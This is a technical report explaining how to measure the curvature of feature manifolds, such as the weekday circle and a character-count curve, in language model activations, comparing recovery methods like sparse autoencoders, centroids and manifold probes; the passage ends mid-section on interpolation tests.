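# Measuring the curvature of feature manifolds inside language models

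## Feature manifolds and what their curvature means

A feature manifold is the set of activation vectors that a neural network uses for the different values of one concept, when those vectors form a curve or a surface. In several language models, the vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vectors for the number of characters since the last line break form a long twisted curve. Curvature is how much the direction of such a curve turns per unit of length. The way a curve bends affects how far apart the vectors for two values are and how well later layers can separate them.

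### The residual stream and the tools for reading it

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the residual stream is the one place where activations accumulate layer by layer, as Manson observed in *Curved Inference* (2025). In Llama 3.2 3B the vector has 3,072 components, so each activation is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

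The linear representation hypothesis is the simplest account of how such a space represents meaning, and it gives each concept its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is the sum of a few such concepts from a very large set. There can be more concepts than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

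A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that puts the second claim into practice. For an activation x, it computes a list of non-negative coefficients z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero, and approximates x as z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …. The vectors D₁, D₂, … are called decoder vectors, and together they form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of the active coefficients, so no one has to specify in advance which concepts to look for.

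To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, labels a set of activations with its values, and fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the label from the activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need labels. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three directions gives a picture of them, and the number of directions needed to cover nearly all the variance estimates the dimension of the flat space they fill.

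A successful linear probe is weak evidence that a model represents a concept along a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an R² of 0.985, although the model represents the count along a curve. The probe measures only the curve's projection onto one direction, and a curve can advance steadily in that direction while bending in several others.

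### Why some concepts need several dimensions

A feature described by two numbers may be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example of the first kind, and a code with one direction per dog breed an example of the second. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to two possibilities, and the two coordinates occur together.

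Days of the week are the standard case and the first of this report's two running examples. Sunday comes just before Monday, but a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. On a circle, every day can be equally far from its two neighbours. Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar decoder vectors, and showed that Mistral 7B relies on one to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The seven days lie near the corners of a heptagon. There was a dispute over whether to call this "non-linear", and they sensibly answer that the circle is linear in that it lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

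The second example, the character-count curve, is not cyclic, so its extra dimensions need a different explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the count to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, so it must distinguish nearby counts, such as 41 and 42, as well as distant ones, such as 41 and 140. Gurnee and colleagues consider placing the counts along a ray. Each step between neighbours would have to exceed the noise, and after 150 steps the last vector would be far longer than the first. Transformers handle such a large range of lengths badly. They also rescale activations before reading them, which discards much of the difference in length and leaves mainly differences in angle, and vectors along a ray can differ in angle by at most half a turn. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all the counts distinct but use 150 dimensions to represent one number. The model instead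 places the counts on a curve that bends through about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe this curve as rippled and interpret the ripples as a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping counts distinct.

A feature manifold has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold, which is one for both the weekday circle and the character count. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold, which is two for an ideal weekday circle and about six for the character count. A curve must bend to have an embedding dimension above one.

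Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put these observations into one formula, in which an activation is a sum of points taken from several manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here each mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, fᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and only a few concepts are present at a time. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The paper offers the formula as a working model and does not claim that real networks obey it. It also describes the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, since in mathematics the word implies a smooth object with points everywhere along it, and the days of the week give only seven points. The formula shows a practical problem that complicates measuring curvature, because the curve of interest is one term in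 a sum and every recorded activation also contains the other terms.

### Tangent, arc length and curvature

Let γ(t) be the point in activation space that stands for the value t of a concept. As t increases, γ(t) traces a curve. The first derivative γ′(t) is the tangent vector: it points along the curve, and its length |γ′(t)| is the speed at which the point moves as t changes. Adding up the speed from t = a to t = b gives the arc length between the two values,

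s = ∫ₐᵇ |γ′(t)| dt,

which is the distance that a traveller on the curve would cover. Dividing the tangent vector by its length gives the unit tangent T, a pure direction. The curvature κ is the rate at which that direction turns per unit of arc length, κ = |dT/ds|. In terms of the two derivatives of γ it is

κ = √( |γ′|² |γ″|² − (γ′·γ″)² ) / |γ′|³.

The formula above comes from splitting the second derivative γ″, which is the acceleration, into two parts. The part along γ′ changes only the point's speed, while the part perpendicular to γ′ changes its direction. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular part has length √( |γ″|² − (γ′·γ″)²/|γ′|² ). Dividing this length by the squared speed gives the turning per unit of distance rather than per unit of t, and rearranging the result gives the formula.

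The formula for κ works in any number of dimensions because it contains only lengths and dot products. Doubling the speed of t also leaves κ unchanged, because γ′ doubles and γ″ quadruples, so the numerator and denominator both grow eightfold. The same holds for any smooth relabelling that keeps the values in order and whose derivative is never zero.

For a circle of radius R, take two perpendicular unit vectors u and v in activation space, a centre c, and

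γ(t) = c + R cos t · u + R sin t · v.

The velocity and acceleration are perpendicular and both have length R, so κ = √(R² · R²)/R³ = 1/R, and smaller circles have higher curvature. The unit of κ is therefore the reciprocal of the unit of activation space. Multiplying every activation by ten divides κ by ten, although no relation between the days has changed. The scale of the residual stream can differ between layers and between models, so unnormalized κ values of 0.02 in one and 0.2 in another may describe the same shape.

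Normalised curvature is the curvature κ multiplied by r, the root-mean-square distance of the curve's points from their centre, so it has no unit. For a circle of radius R, κ is 1/R and r equals R, so the normalised curvature is 1 whatever the circle's size.

Normalised curvature can vary widely along a single curve. If the weekday circle is squashed into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with seven points evenly spaced in t, its normalised curvature is about 0.4 on the flat sides and about 3.2 at the two sharp ends. An average would hide this eightfold difference, so the profile along the curve is usually worth reporting. Curvature also responds strongly to small, fast ripples, because differentiating twice multiplies the amplitude of a motion of m cycles by m². For example, take a circle of radius 1 and add, in two further dimensions, a circular motion of radius 0.3 that goes round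 three times for each turn of the main circle. The addition contributes only 8 per cent of the variance but raises the normalised curvature from 1 to about 1.66. A plot of the first two principal components would not show this ripple.

The root-mean-square of normalised curvature, averaged over arc length, is at least 1 for any closed curve, and only a circle reaches 1. (Integrating (γ − c)·γ″ by parts once around the loop gives minus its total length, and the bound then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) An open curve can score lower, down to 0 for a straight line. A score near 1 is therefore close to the minimum for the days of the week, which form a closed curve, but it indicates real bending for the character count, which forms an open one.

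### Intrinsic and extrinsic curvature

Intrinsic curvature can be detected by measuring lengths and angles on the manifold itself, while extrinsic curvature can be detected only from the surrounding space. A curve has no intrinsic curvature. Cutting a ring of wire and pulling it straight changes no distance along the wire, so no measurement along the wire could have revealed the bend.

Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds* that the intrinsic curvature of any one-dimensional manifold is zero at every point. The intrinsic measures used in earlier work on the geometry of deep networks therefore cannot detect the bending of a ring. Because rings are common in the brain-cell recordings they study, they use an extrinsic measure instead, the mean curvature vector. This vector is perpendicular to the manifold, and its length is inversely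 proportional to the radius of the best-fitting sphere. The weekday circle and the character-count curve are also one-dimensional, so all their bending is extrinsic.

Extrinsic curvature depends on how a curve sits in the space around it. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a weight matrix that stretches one direction more than another can turn that circle into an ellipse. This changes the curvature κ at almost every point, but the days keep their order and the loop stays closed. A concept's curvature in the residual stream and its curvature after projection by an attention head are therefore separate quantities, and anyone reporting a measurement has to specify which space it refers to.

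A two-dimensional manifold can bend by different amounts in different directions, so one number per point is no longer enough to describe its curvature. *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (Levada, 2026) describes the standard tools, the first and second fundamental forms. The first records lengths and angles within the surface. The second gives, for each direction of travel, the part of the acceleration that points out of the surface. A flat sheet and a cylinder rolled from it have the same first form but different second forms. The largest and smallest bending at a point are the principal curvatures. Their average, the mean curvature, is extrinsic, while their product, the Gaussian curvature, is intrinsic, as Gauss proved. The cylinder has nonzero mean curvature but zero Gaussian curvature. A sphere of radius R has Gaussian curvature 1/R², so it cannot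 be flattened without distorting distances. In activation space, a surface can bend into thousands of perpendicular directions, so the second fundamental form gives a vector instead of the single number it gives in three-dimensional space.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a surface of this sort in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They asked seven open models what lies close to a given star or constellation, without mentioning coordinates, and found that a linear map could read positions on the celestial sphere from the activations. In all but one model, the median error for an object left out of the fit fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. They also tested whether a flat star chart would explain the data equally well. A flat chart has to cut the sky open somewhere, and the coordinate containing the cut got a weight of zero or below, which counts against the flat chart.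 They believe theirs is the first curved feature manifold found with more than one dimension that does not split into simpler ones. Bhalla and colleagues had reported colours on a paraboloid in Llama 3.1 8B a few months before, so whether the sky sphere is the first depends on whether the paraboloid can be split.

### Paths of processing

Many papers on language models use "curvature" to mean how sharply the activations for a single text change direction as it passes through the network. A search for the term will return more of these papers than of the kind described so far.

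One version measures curvature from token to token. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, fix a layer, subtract each token's activation from the next one's, and take the angle between consecutive differences. The average angle over a passage measures how crooked the path is. In Gemma 2 27B, the path of natural text becomes straighter towards the middle layers, and shuffling the tokens weakens this effect. They connect the straightening with prediction, since a straight path is easier to extend. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same angle, averaged over a short window of preceding positions. Neither paper divides the angle by a length, so it is not κ.

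The other version measures curvature across layers. Manson follows one token's residual stream through the network and applies the formula for κ given above, but with a dot product that weights directions by their effect on the model's output scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, the path bends more when a prompt carries a stronger emotional or moral charge, and in Gemma 3 1B the distinction is weaker. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) computes curvature both across words and across layers.

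A third usage of "curvature" describes the whole cloud of hidden states at a layer rather than a path through it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the variance around each point lies outside the local flat approximation, and reports a value on the order of 10⁻⁵. This is compatible with a strongly bent character-count curve, because the cloud mixes every concept in the text, while the count curve appears only after averaging out the other concepts.

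Processing paths and feature manifolds differ in what t stands for. In a processing path, t is the position in the text or the layer number, and the curve belongs to one input. In a feature manifold, t is the value of a concept, such as Tuesday or 42 characters, and each point summarises many inputs read at the same layer. The two can overlap. As Claude 3.5 Haiku processes a line, the character count rises with each token, so the word-to-word path includes movement along the count curve. The path also includes everything else that changes from one word to the next, and the angle between two steps does not separate the count from these other changes.

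## Recovering the points of a manifold from activations

Measuring the curvature of the weekday circle starts with separating the point for each day from whatever else the activations contain. The available methods need different amounts of labelled data, and each distorts the recovered shape, some by adding bends that the model's curve doesn't have and others by smoothing away real bends.

### Clusters of decoder vectors

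Engels and colleagues start from a trained SAE and need no labels. Suppose a model stores the day of the week in a plane. Two decoder vectors could span the plane, but the SAE would then have to activate both for almost every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training is more likely to produce many decoder vectors that fan out through the plane, so that a few are enough for any one day. Neighbours in the fan have a high cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1), so a clustering algorithm can group the fan's vectors together.

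One method clusters the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), runs the SAE on a large set of activations, and reconstructs them using only the units in one cluster. It skips activations for which none of those units is active. The last step is to apply PCA to the reconstructions and inspect pairs of components for circles and similar shapes. In a toy test with two circles in perpendicular planes, this method recovered both almost exactly.

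About 25,000 decoder vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 were sorted into 1,000 clusters. The Mistral 7B dictionary, with 65,536 vectors, was too large for the same algorithm, so each vector was linked to its two most similar neighbours, links with a similarity below 0.5 were cut, and each connected group was treated as a cluster. If the threshold is too low, all the vectors merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, each vector forms its own. The weekday cluster appears across a fairly wide range of thresholds in between.

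Two scores help to find the interesting clusters. Both apply to a two-dimensional cloud of reconstructed points f. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the two coordinates of f after a rotation, I is their mutual information (how much knowing one tells about the other), and the minimum runs over 1,000 rotation angles. A low value means that some rotation splits the cloud into two nearly independent features. The ε-mixture index is

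M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. It is the largest share of points that fit into one thin band across the plane, with ε = 0.1. A high value suggests that much of the cloud belongs to a lower-dimensional feature. In synthetic tests, a probable mixture scored 64 per cent and an irreducible feature 18 per cent.

Engels and colleagues ranked the GPT-2 clusters by S(f) × (1 − M_ε(f)), averaged over several planes. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000. When the scores were combined differently, the months fell to 105th. The indices are therefore useful for shortlisting clusters, but someone still has to look at the plots. In Mistral 7B, the researchers looked at about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found clear circles only for days and months. Those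 circles also included points for words the researchers had not looked for, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

Neither index measures bending, and choosing planes by eye introduces a bias. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed a circle most clearly. This is reasonable for discovery, but a curvature computed in a plane chosen because it shows a circle will tend towards 1, the normalised curvature of a circle.

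The second and third components usually gave the clearest plane, because the first component tracked how strongly the cluster was active. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, and the decoder vectors in a cluster point in broadly similar directions, so a stronger activation moves the reconstruction outwards along a ray. The rays for the seven days of the week surround a common axis and form a cone whose cross-section is the circle.

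Differences in intensity between days can look like curvature. Suppose the true cross-section is a circle of radius 1, but the average intensity rises and falls by 10 per cent three times around the circle. A smooth curve through the averages then has a normalised curvature that varies between 0 and about 1.66 in the plane of the circle, instead of being 1 everywhere. Rescaling every point to the same intensity before averaging removes this effect, because the points then all lie on one cross-section of the cone.

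### How an SAE covers a curve

The number of units an SAE needs to represent a curve depends on how many can be active at once. If the curve is a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin and only one unit can be active, each reconstruction is a multiple of one decoder vector. The smallest possible error is then the sine of the angle between that vector and the target point, so keeping every error below 5 per cent of the radius takes 63 evenly spaced decoder vectors. If two units can be active, four decoder vectors reproduce the circle exactly, with two pointing in opposite directions along each of two perpendicular axes.

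In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of decoder vectors a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs to reconstruct a multidimensional feature. If a feature of length t varies in all directions of a d-dimensional subspace, and the SAE reconstructs it to within ε using k < d active units, the number of decoder vectors must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a circle and one active unit, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. Once k reaches d, d basis vectors are enough if coefficients may be negative. They also prove that a penalty on the sum of the coefficients favors extra decoder vectors even when a basis is available, so allowing more active units doesn't remove the incentive to split a feature. In Mistral 7B, they identified 77 SAE units that respond to month names,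 and the 12 main ones supplied only 28 per cent of that set's activation.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, one small group of units, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, reconstructs every point. In tiling, each unit responds only to part of the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when the parts hardly overlap and activity passes from one unit to the next along the curve. It is called dilution when several overlapping units are active at every point and the whole group is much larger than the embedding dimension.

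They built a benchmark to test when each case arises. It has 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, helices, spheres and tori, placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point is a sum of points from several manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 units, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time, and measured how much of each manifold's variance could be reconstructed from a number of units close to its embedding dimension. The score peaked at about four active units. With fewer, the SAE shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of units, and with many more it diluted them.

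The best SAE in the benchmark, with only four active units, couldn't capture everything in a typical data point, because the test data mixed four manifolds at a time and most of them need at least two dimensions each. Grouping units by how often they fired together sorted them by manifold most cleanly at 8 to 16 active units, so the best setting also depends on the test.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They found dilution, in that the reconstruction of a manifold, on average, kept improving well after the number of units had passed the manifold's embedding dimension. For calendar years, most SAEs had some units that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that represented the decade.

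Their results also cast doubt on clustering by cosine similarity. For colours, days and temperatures, they took the three most useful units per manifold and tested which similarity measures grouped units from the same manifold. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed. Two measures based on co-activation worked best, and the better known of these is the probability that one unit is active given that another is. The test covered only nine units, however, and Engels and colleagues did find the calendar circles by cosine similarity. Both results make sense if cosine similarity finds only manifolds whose decoder vectors are separated by small angles. It may also miss some of a manifold's units, and each missing unit leaves a gap in the recovered curve.

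Tiling might also leave an SAE with too few units for rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a toy circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they went from 4 units to 8, 24 and beyond. They then modelled how an SAE divides N units among features, assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and the loss on a manifold with n units falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, extra units on common manifolds reduce the loss more than units for rare concepts do, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features.

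It isn't known whether real SAEs have this problem. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius of their toy data vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped at about two units per dimension, which for a circle is the four-unit solution above. A varying radius may be more realistic, since the calendar clusters vary in intensity, but the dilution in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that real SAEs don't reach such a compact solution. Michaud and colleagues also leave open what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions, as the character-count curve does.

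### Kinks at the decoder vectors

Tiling matters for curvature because Engels and colleagues take their points from the SAE's reconstruction. As long as the same units stay active, a standard SAE applies one fixed linear map plus a shift to the activation. With a single active unit, the reconstruction can only slide along a straight line. Now let activity pass steadily between two neighbouring units with decoder vectors D₁ and D₂, so that z₁ = 1 − s and z₂ = s. The reconstruction is

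D₁ + s(D₂ − D₁),

which is a straight chord from D₁ to D₂ with zero curvature. At D₂, the first unit switches off, a third one switches on, and the path turns abruptly towards D₃. All the turning of the original curve is now in the kinks at the decoder vectors.

An SAE with twelve decoder vectors evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 would reconstruct the circle as a twelve-sided polygon. The polygon is never more than 3.4 per cent of the radius from the circle, so it explains over 99.8 per cent of the variance. But its curvature, estimated from 120 evenly spaced points, is about 10 at the twelve corners and 0 at the other 108 points, while the circle's curvature is 1 everywhere. Doubling the number of points doubles the estimate at the corners. High explained variance is therefore not evidence that an SAE has preserved curvature.

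In practice, coefficients don't change over quite so neatly. Bhalla and colleagues still saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where individual units reconstructed local patches and their sum approximated the manifold piece by piece. One advantage of dilution here is that it spreads the turning over more and smaller kinks.

A better way to use a cluster is to project the original activations onto the subspace its decoder vectors span. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues found that this recovered the continuous shape more faithfully than the cluster's own reconstruction did. A projection applies the same linear map to every point, so it can't create kinks. But it also keeps variation from any other concept that overlaps the subspace, so the points still need averaging. Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs divide a manifold among very different units but give largely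 the same positions along it, so repeating a measurement with a second SAE is a sensible check.

Another option is to train an SAE built from groups of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's version selects which groups are active and lets all the coordinates within an active group vary freely, so a curve can bend inside a group without units switching on or off. In Mistral 7B, the centroids of the twelve months formed a complete ring within a single group. However, this kind of SAE reconstructs the activations as a whole less accurately. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same idea to vision models, where the recovered concepts typically have two to four dimensions. A group with fewer dimensions than the curve spans would lose the bends in the remaining dimensions.

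### Averages for each value

When the concept and its values are known in advance, averaging is a simpler way to recover the points. The researcher writes prompts for each value, records the activations at one layer, and takes the centroid of each value's activations. Suppose every activation is the sum of a point φ(z) for the value z and a term η for the rest of the text. If every value appears in the same set of sentences, the average of η is the same vector for every value, so it shifts the whole curve without changing its curvature.

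Averaging activations over natural text can fail to cancel the effects of context. If "Friday" occurs more often in informal writing than "Monday" does, its centroid includes more of the model's representation of informality, and the curve bends in that direction at Friday. Averaging over more text doesn't help, because the error is the same in every sample. Random differences between prompts do average out, but with few prompts per value, the remaining noise makes the curve jagged and its measured curvature too high.

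*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) is a typical application. It uses activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, a late layer chosen so that the model has already finished computing the concept. PCA on the activations from all prompts reduces them to 64 dimensions. Each value's centroid is the average of the reduced activations over all prompts whose correct answer is that value, and a smooth curve joins the centroids in order. PCA can remove small ripples in the manifold along with the noise. PCA on the seven weekday centroids instead needn't discard anything, because they span at most six dimensions.

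Continuous concepts such as temperature and hue must be divided into bins before averaging, and wide bins smooth out ripples in the curve. Each bin's centroid averages over a stretch of the curve, so it falls slightly inside the bend. For a harmonic that completes m cycles around a closed loop, averaging over bins of angular width 2w multiplies the amplitude by sin(mw)/(mw). With ten bins, the lowest harmonic keeps 98 per cent of its amplitude and the third keeps 86 per cent. Because curvature depends strongly on the higher harmonics, bins should be much narrower than the shortest ripple of interest.

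### One classifier per value

Another method is to train a classifier for each value of the feature, for example to separate activations at a character count of 42 from all others. The classifiers' weight vectors, taken in order of value, also trace a curve. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) credits this approach to Yocum and colleagues and to the character-count study by Gurnee and colleagues.

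The weight vectors are directions for reading a value out of the activations, and they generally differ from the points at which the model stores it. Take the simplest classifier, a least-squares regression on a label that is 1 for the chosen value and 0 for the rest. If all values are equally common, its weight vector for value k is proportional to

C⁻¹(μₖ − μ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, μₖ the centroid for value k and μ the overall average. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the activations vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little.

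The effect on curvature can be large and go in either direction. In the earlier example, a circle of radius 1 has a ripple of radius 0.3 that goes round three times. If nothing else in the activations varies, the ripple in the weight vectors is 3.3 times as large as the main circle. The normalised curvature falls from 1.66 to 1.03 because the weight vectors trace nearly the same circle three times. If other content varies strongly and equally in all directions, C⁻¹ changes little more than the overall scale, and the distortion almost disappears.

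Multiplying the weight vectors by C recovers the centroids relative to the overall average, exactly for least squares and approximately for logistic regression. Classifiers are therefore better for finding a subspace where the values are easy to tell apart than for supplying the points themselves. The centroids can then be projected onto that subspace.

A probe trained to map activations onto a predetermined shape is unsuitable for measuring curvature. Engels and colleagues trained one for their patching experiments that maps each weekday to its assigned point on a unit circle. Whenever such a probe fits well, its outputs lie near a circle, whatever shape the weekday activations form in the model.

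### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary linear probe has a target chosen in advance, such as the release year of a film. Modell's Manifold Probe learns the target as well. It assumes that an activation is the sum of φ(z) and other content that is statistically independent of z, and it writes the manifold as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where the u's are fixed vectors in activation space and the f's are functions of the concept value. For an ideal weekday circle, two functions are enough, a sine and a cosine.

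The first stage finds the functions. Given activations xᵢ with concept values zᵢ, it chooses f, w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w |w|² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The sum measures how badly a linear function of the activations predicts f. The λ_w term keeps the weights small, and the λ_f term penalises functions that bend sharply. Each f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since f = 0 would otherwise be a trivial solution, and each new function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The second stage regresses the activations on each function fₖ to get the vector uₖ.

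No trial-and-error search is necessary for the first stage. Modell writes f(z) = β·h(z), where h is a list of fixed basis functions and β their coefficients. The basis consists of cubic B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of cubic pieces, each covering a short range of z. For any β, the best w follows from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Substituting that w into the objective leaves a quadratic expression in β, and minimising it at fixed variance is an eigenvalue problem:

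Mβ = νΣβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n.

Here H contains the centred values of the basis functions for all n examples, A maps any list of target values to its ridge predictions, and S expresses the bending penalty in terms of β. The eigenvectors with the smallest ν give the functions that the activations predict best when the bending penalty is included. In practice, Modell fits the functions one at a time by alternating between two ridge regressions, which makes it possible to choose λ_w and λ_f separately for each function using a standard statistical criterion.

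Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b using two datasets, 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each dataset was used for training and half for testing. At layer 16, the best-predicted function of release date was almost the date itself, as earlier work with linear probes would suggest. Five further functions, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test data. For places, the probe predicted the best function more accurately than either latitude or longitude, and many of the 32 rotated functions picked out individual states.

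The extra functions are evidence that the curve bends, because if the model stored dates along a straight line, no function uncorrelated with the date would be linearly predictable. The R² values don't measure how much it bends, since a function can be easy to predict and still correspond to a very short vector u. Measuring curvature requires the whole fitted curve φ(z).

Modell also tested whether the model uses the date curve, by adding a multiple of φ(z) for a target year to the activation at the end of a title. In some layers this made the model more likely to complete a prompt about the release date with a year close to the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20.

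With unlimited data and no penalties, the Manifold Probe would recover the same curve as the centroids, because the average activation at a fixed z is φ(z) plus a constant. The probe has the advantage of pooling neighbouring values, so it can handle thousands of distinct dates without bins. With either method, the curve can also reflect other content that is correlated with the value. For example, songs from the 1950s and the 2010s differ in more than their dates, and the fitted curve may include some of those differences.

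The bending penalty lowers the estimated curvature, because curvature depends on the second derivative of φ, and φ is built from functions whose second derivatives the penalty keeps small. For a sinusoid of fixed variance, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the number of cycles, so it is 81 times as large for three cycles as for one. As a result, the probe either recovers fast ripples as smoother than they are or ranks them too low to be among the d functions that the researcher keeps. Unlike the true κ, the penalty also depends on how z is labelled, because f″ differs between a calendar year and its logarithm. Anyone estimating curvature with this probe should repeat the fit with several values of λ_f and d and report how much the estimate changes.

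Modell estimates that the method needs on the order of tens of thousands of examples for a large model. When fewer are available, Modell recommends first reducing the dimension with PCA, but this adds PCA's biases to the bias from the penalty.

### Choosing a method

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten recovery methods on six concepts and four models. They sampled points from each recovered shape, inserted them into the model, and scored whether the resulting text was about the concept and covered its range. Flat subspaces with an offset did better than single directions and subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the offset. Splines through centroids were competitive with the best methods, but they apply only to concepts with ordered values, which in this test were days and years. These scores are a poor guide for measuring curvature because a flat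 subspace can score well without specifying any curve inside it.

Centroids from a balanced set of sentences are the natural choice for the weekday circle, and an SAE cluster is a useful check that the circle also appears in ordinary text. For a finely graded quantity such as a release date, the Manifold Probe uses the data better, but its result is best read as a lower estimate of the curvature. The table lists the main bias of each method.

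| Method | Data needed | Expected bias in curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from an SAE cluster | A trained SAE and plenty of unlabelled text | Near zero between decoder vectors, with spikes at them; uneven intensity adds false bends |
| Activations projected onto the cluster's subspace | The same, plus labels for averaging | No kinks; too low if the cluster lacks some of the curve's dimensions |
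| SAE with groups of directions | Enough activations to train a new SAE | No kinks within a group; too low if the group has too few dimensions |
| Centroids followed by PCA | Labelled prompts, ideally with every value in every sentence | Too high with few prompts per value; too low with wide bins or few components |
| One classifier per value | Many labelled activations for each value | Either direction, until the weights are multiplied by the covariance matrix |
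| Manifold Probe | Tens of thousands of labelled examples | Too low, because of the bending penalty and the omitted functions |

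## Checking whether a curve runs between the points

Averaging gives seven centroids, one for each day of the week, and infinitely many smooth curves pass through them. If the centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the circle has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Another curve can pass through the same points but bulge outwards by 10 per cent of the radius halfway between neighbours, with a curvature of about 2.9 at the top of each bulge. The curvature between the days therefore depends on how the researcher chose to interpolate.

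The curvature of a fitted curve describes the model only if the model uses the space between the points. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call this the continuous manifold assumption, meaning that points all along the curve stand for meaningful values of the concept. They ask for evidence that activations between the points occur naturally and affect later layers as intermediate values should. The usual definitions don't require the values to be continuous. For example, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two, so both a circle and a set of seven separate points qualify.

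### Early and late on a Monday

Engels and colleagues described their calendar circles as mostly discontinuous. Apart from a few words such as "weekend", nothing lay between neighbouring days or months. To see whether a model could fill the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the activations from layer 30 of 32 onto the plane of the plain weekday names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

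This is suggestive, but the evidence consists of plots. Engels and colleagues didn't test whether later layers use the shifts, or compare them with shifts from phrases unrelated to time.

Steering experiments also seemed to support a continuous ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moving an activation along a ring fitted at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B shifted probability gradually from one day to the next. Appapogu and colleagues steered text towards days of the week using points sampled evenly along such a ring, including the arcs between days, and this method performed best overall. But a ring through seven separate regions, each producing one day, could score just as well on their benchmark.

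### Steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the ring by measuring how strongly a model responds to small movements along it. The idea comes from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who took two prompts that differ only in the last word and moved the activation in a straight line from the first prompt's value to the second's. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts were similar, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger and better-trained models, although Gemma was an exception.

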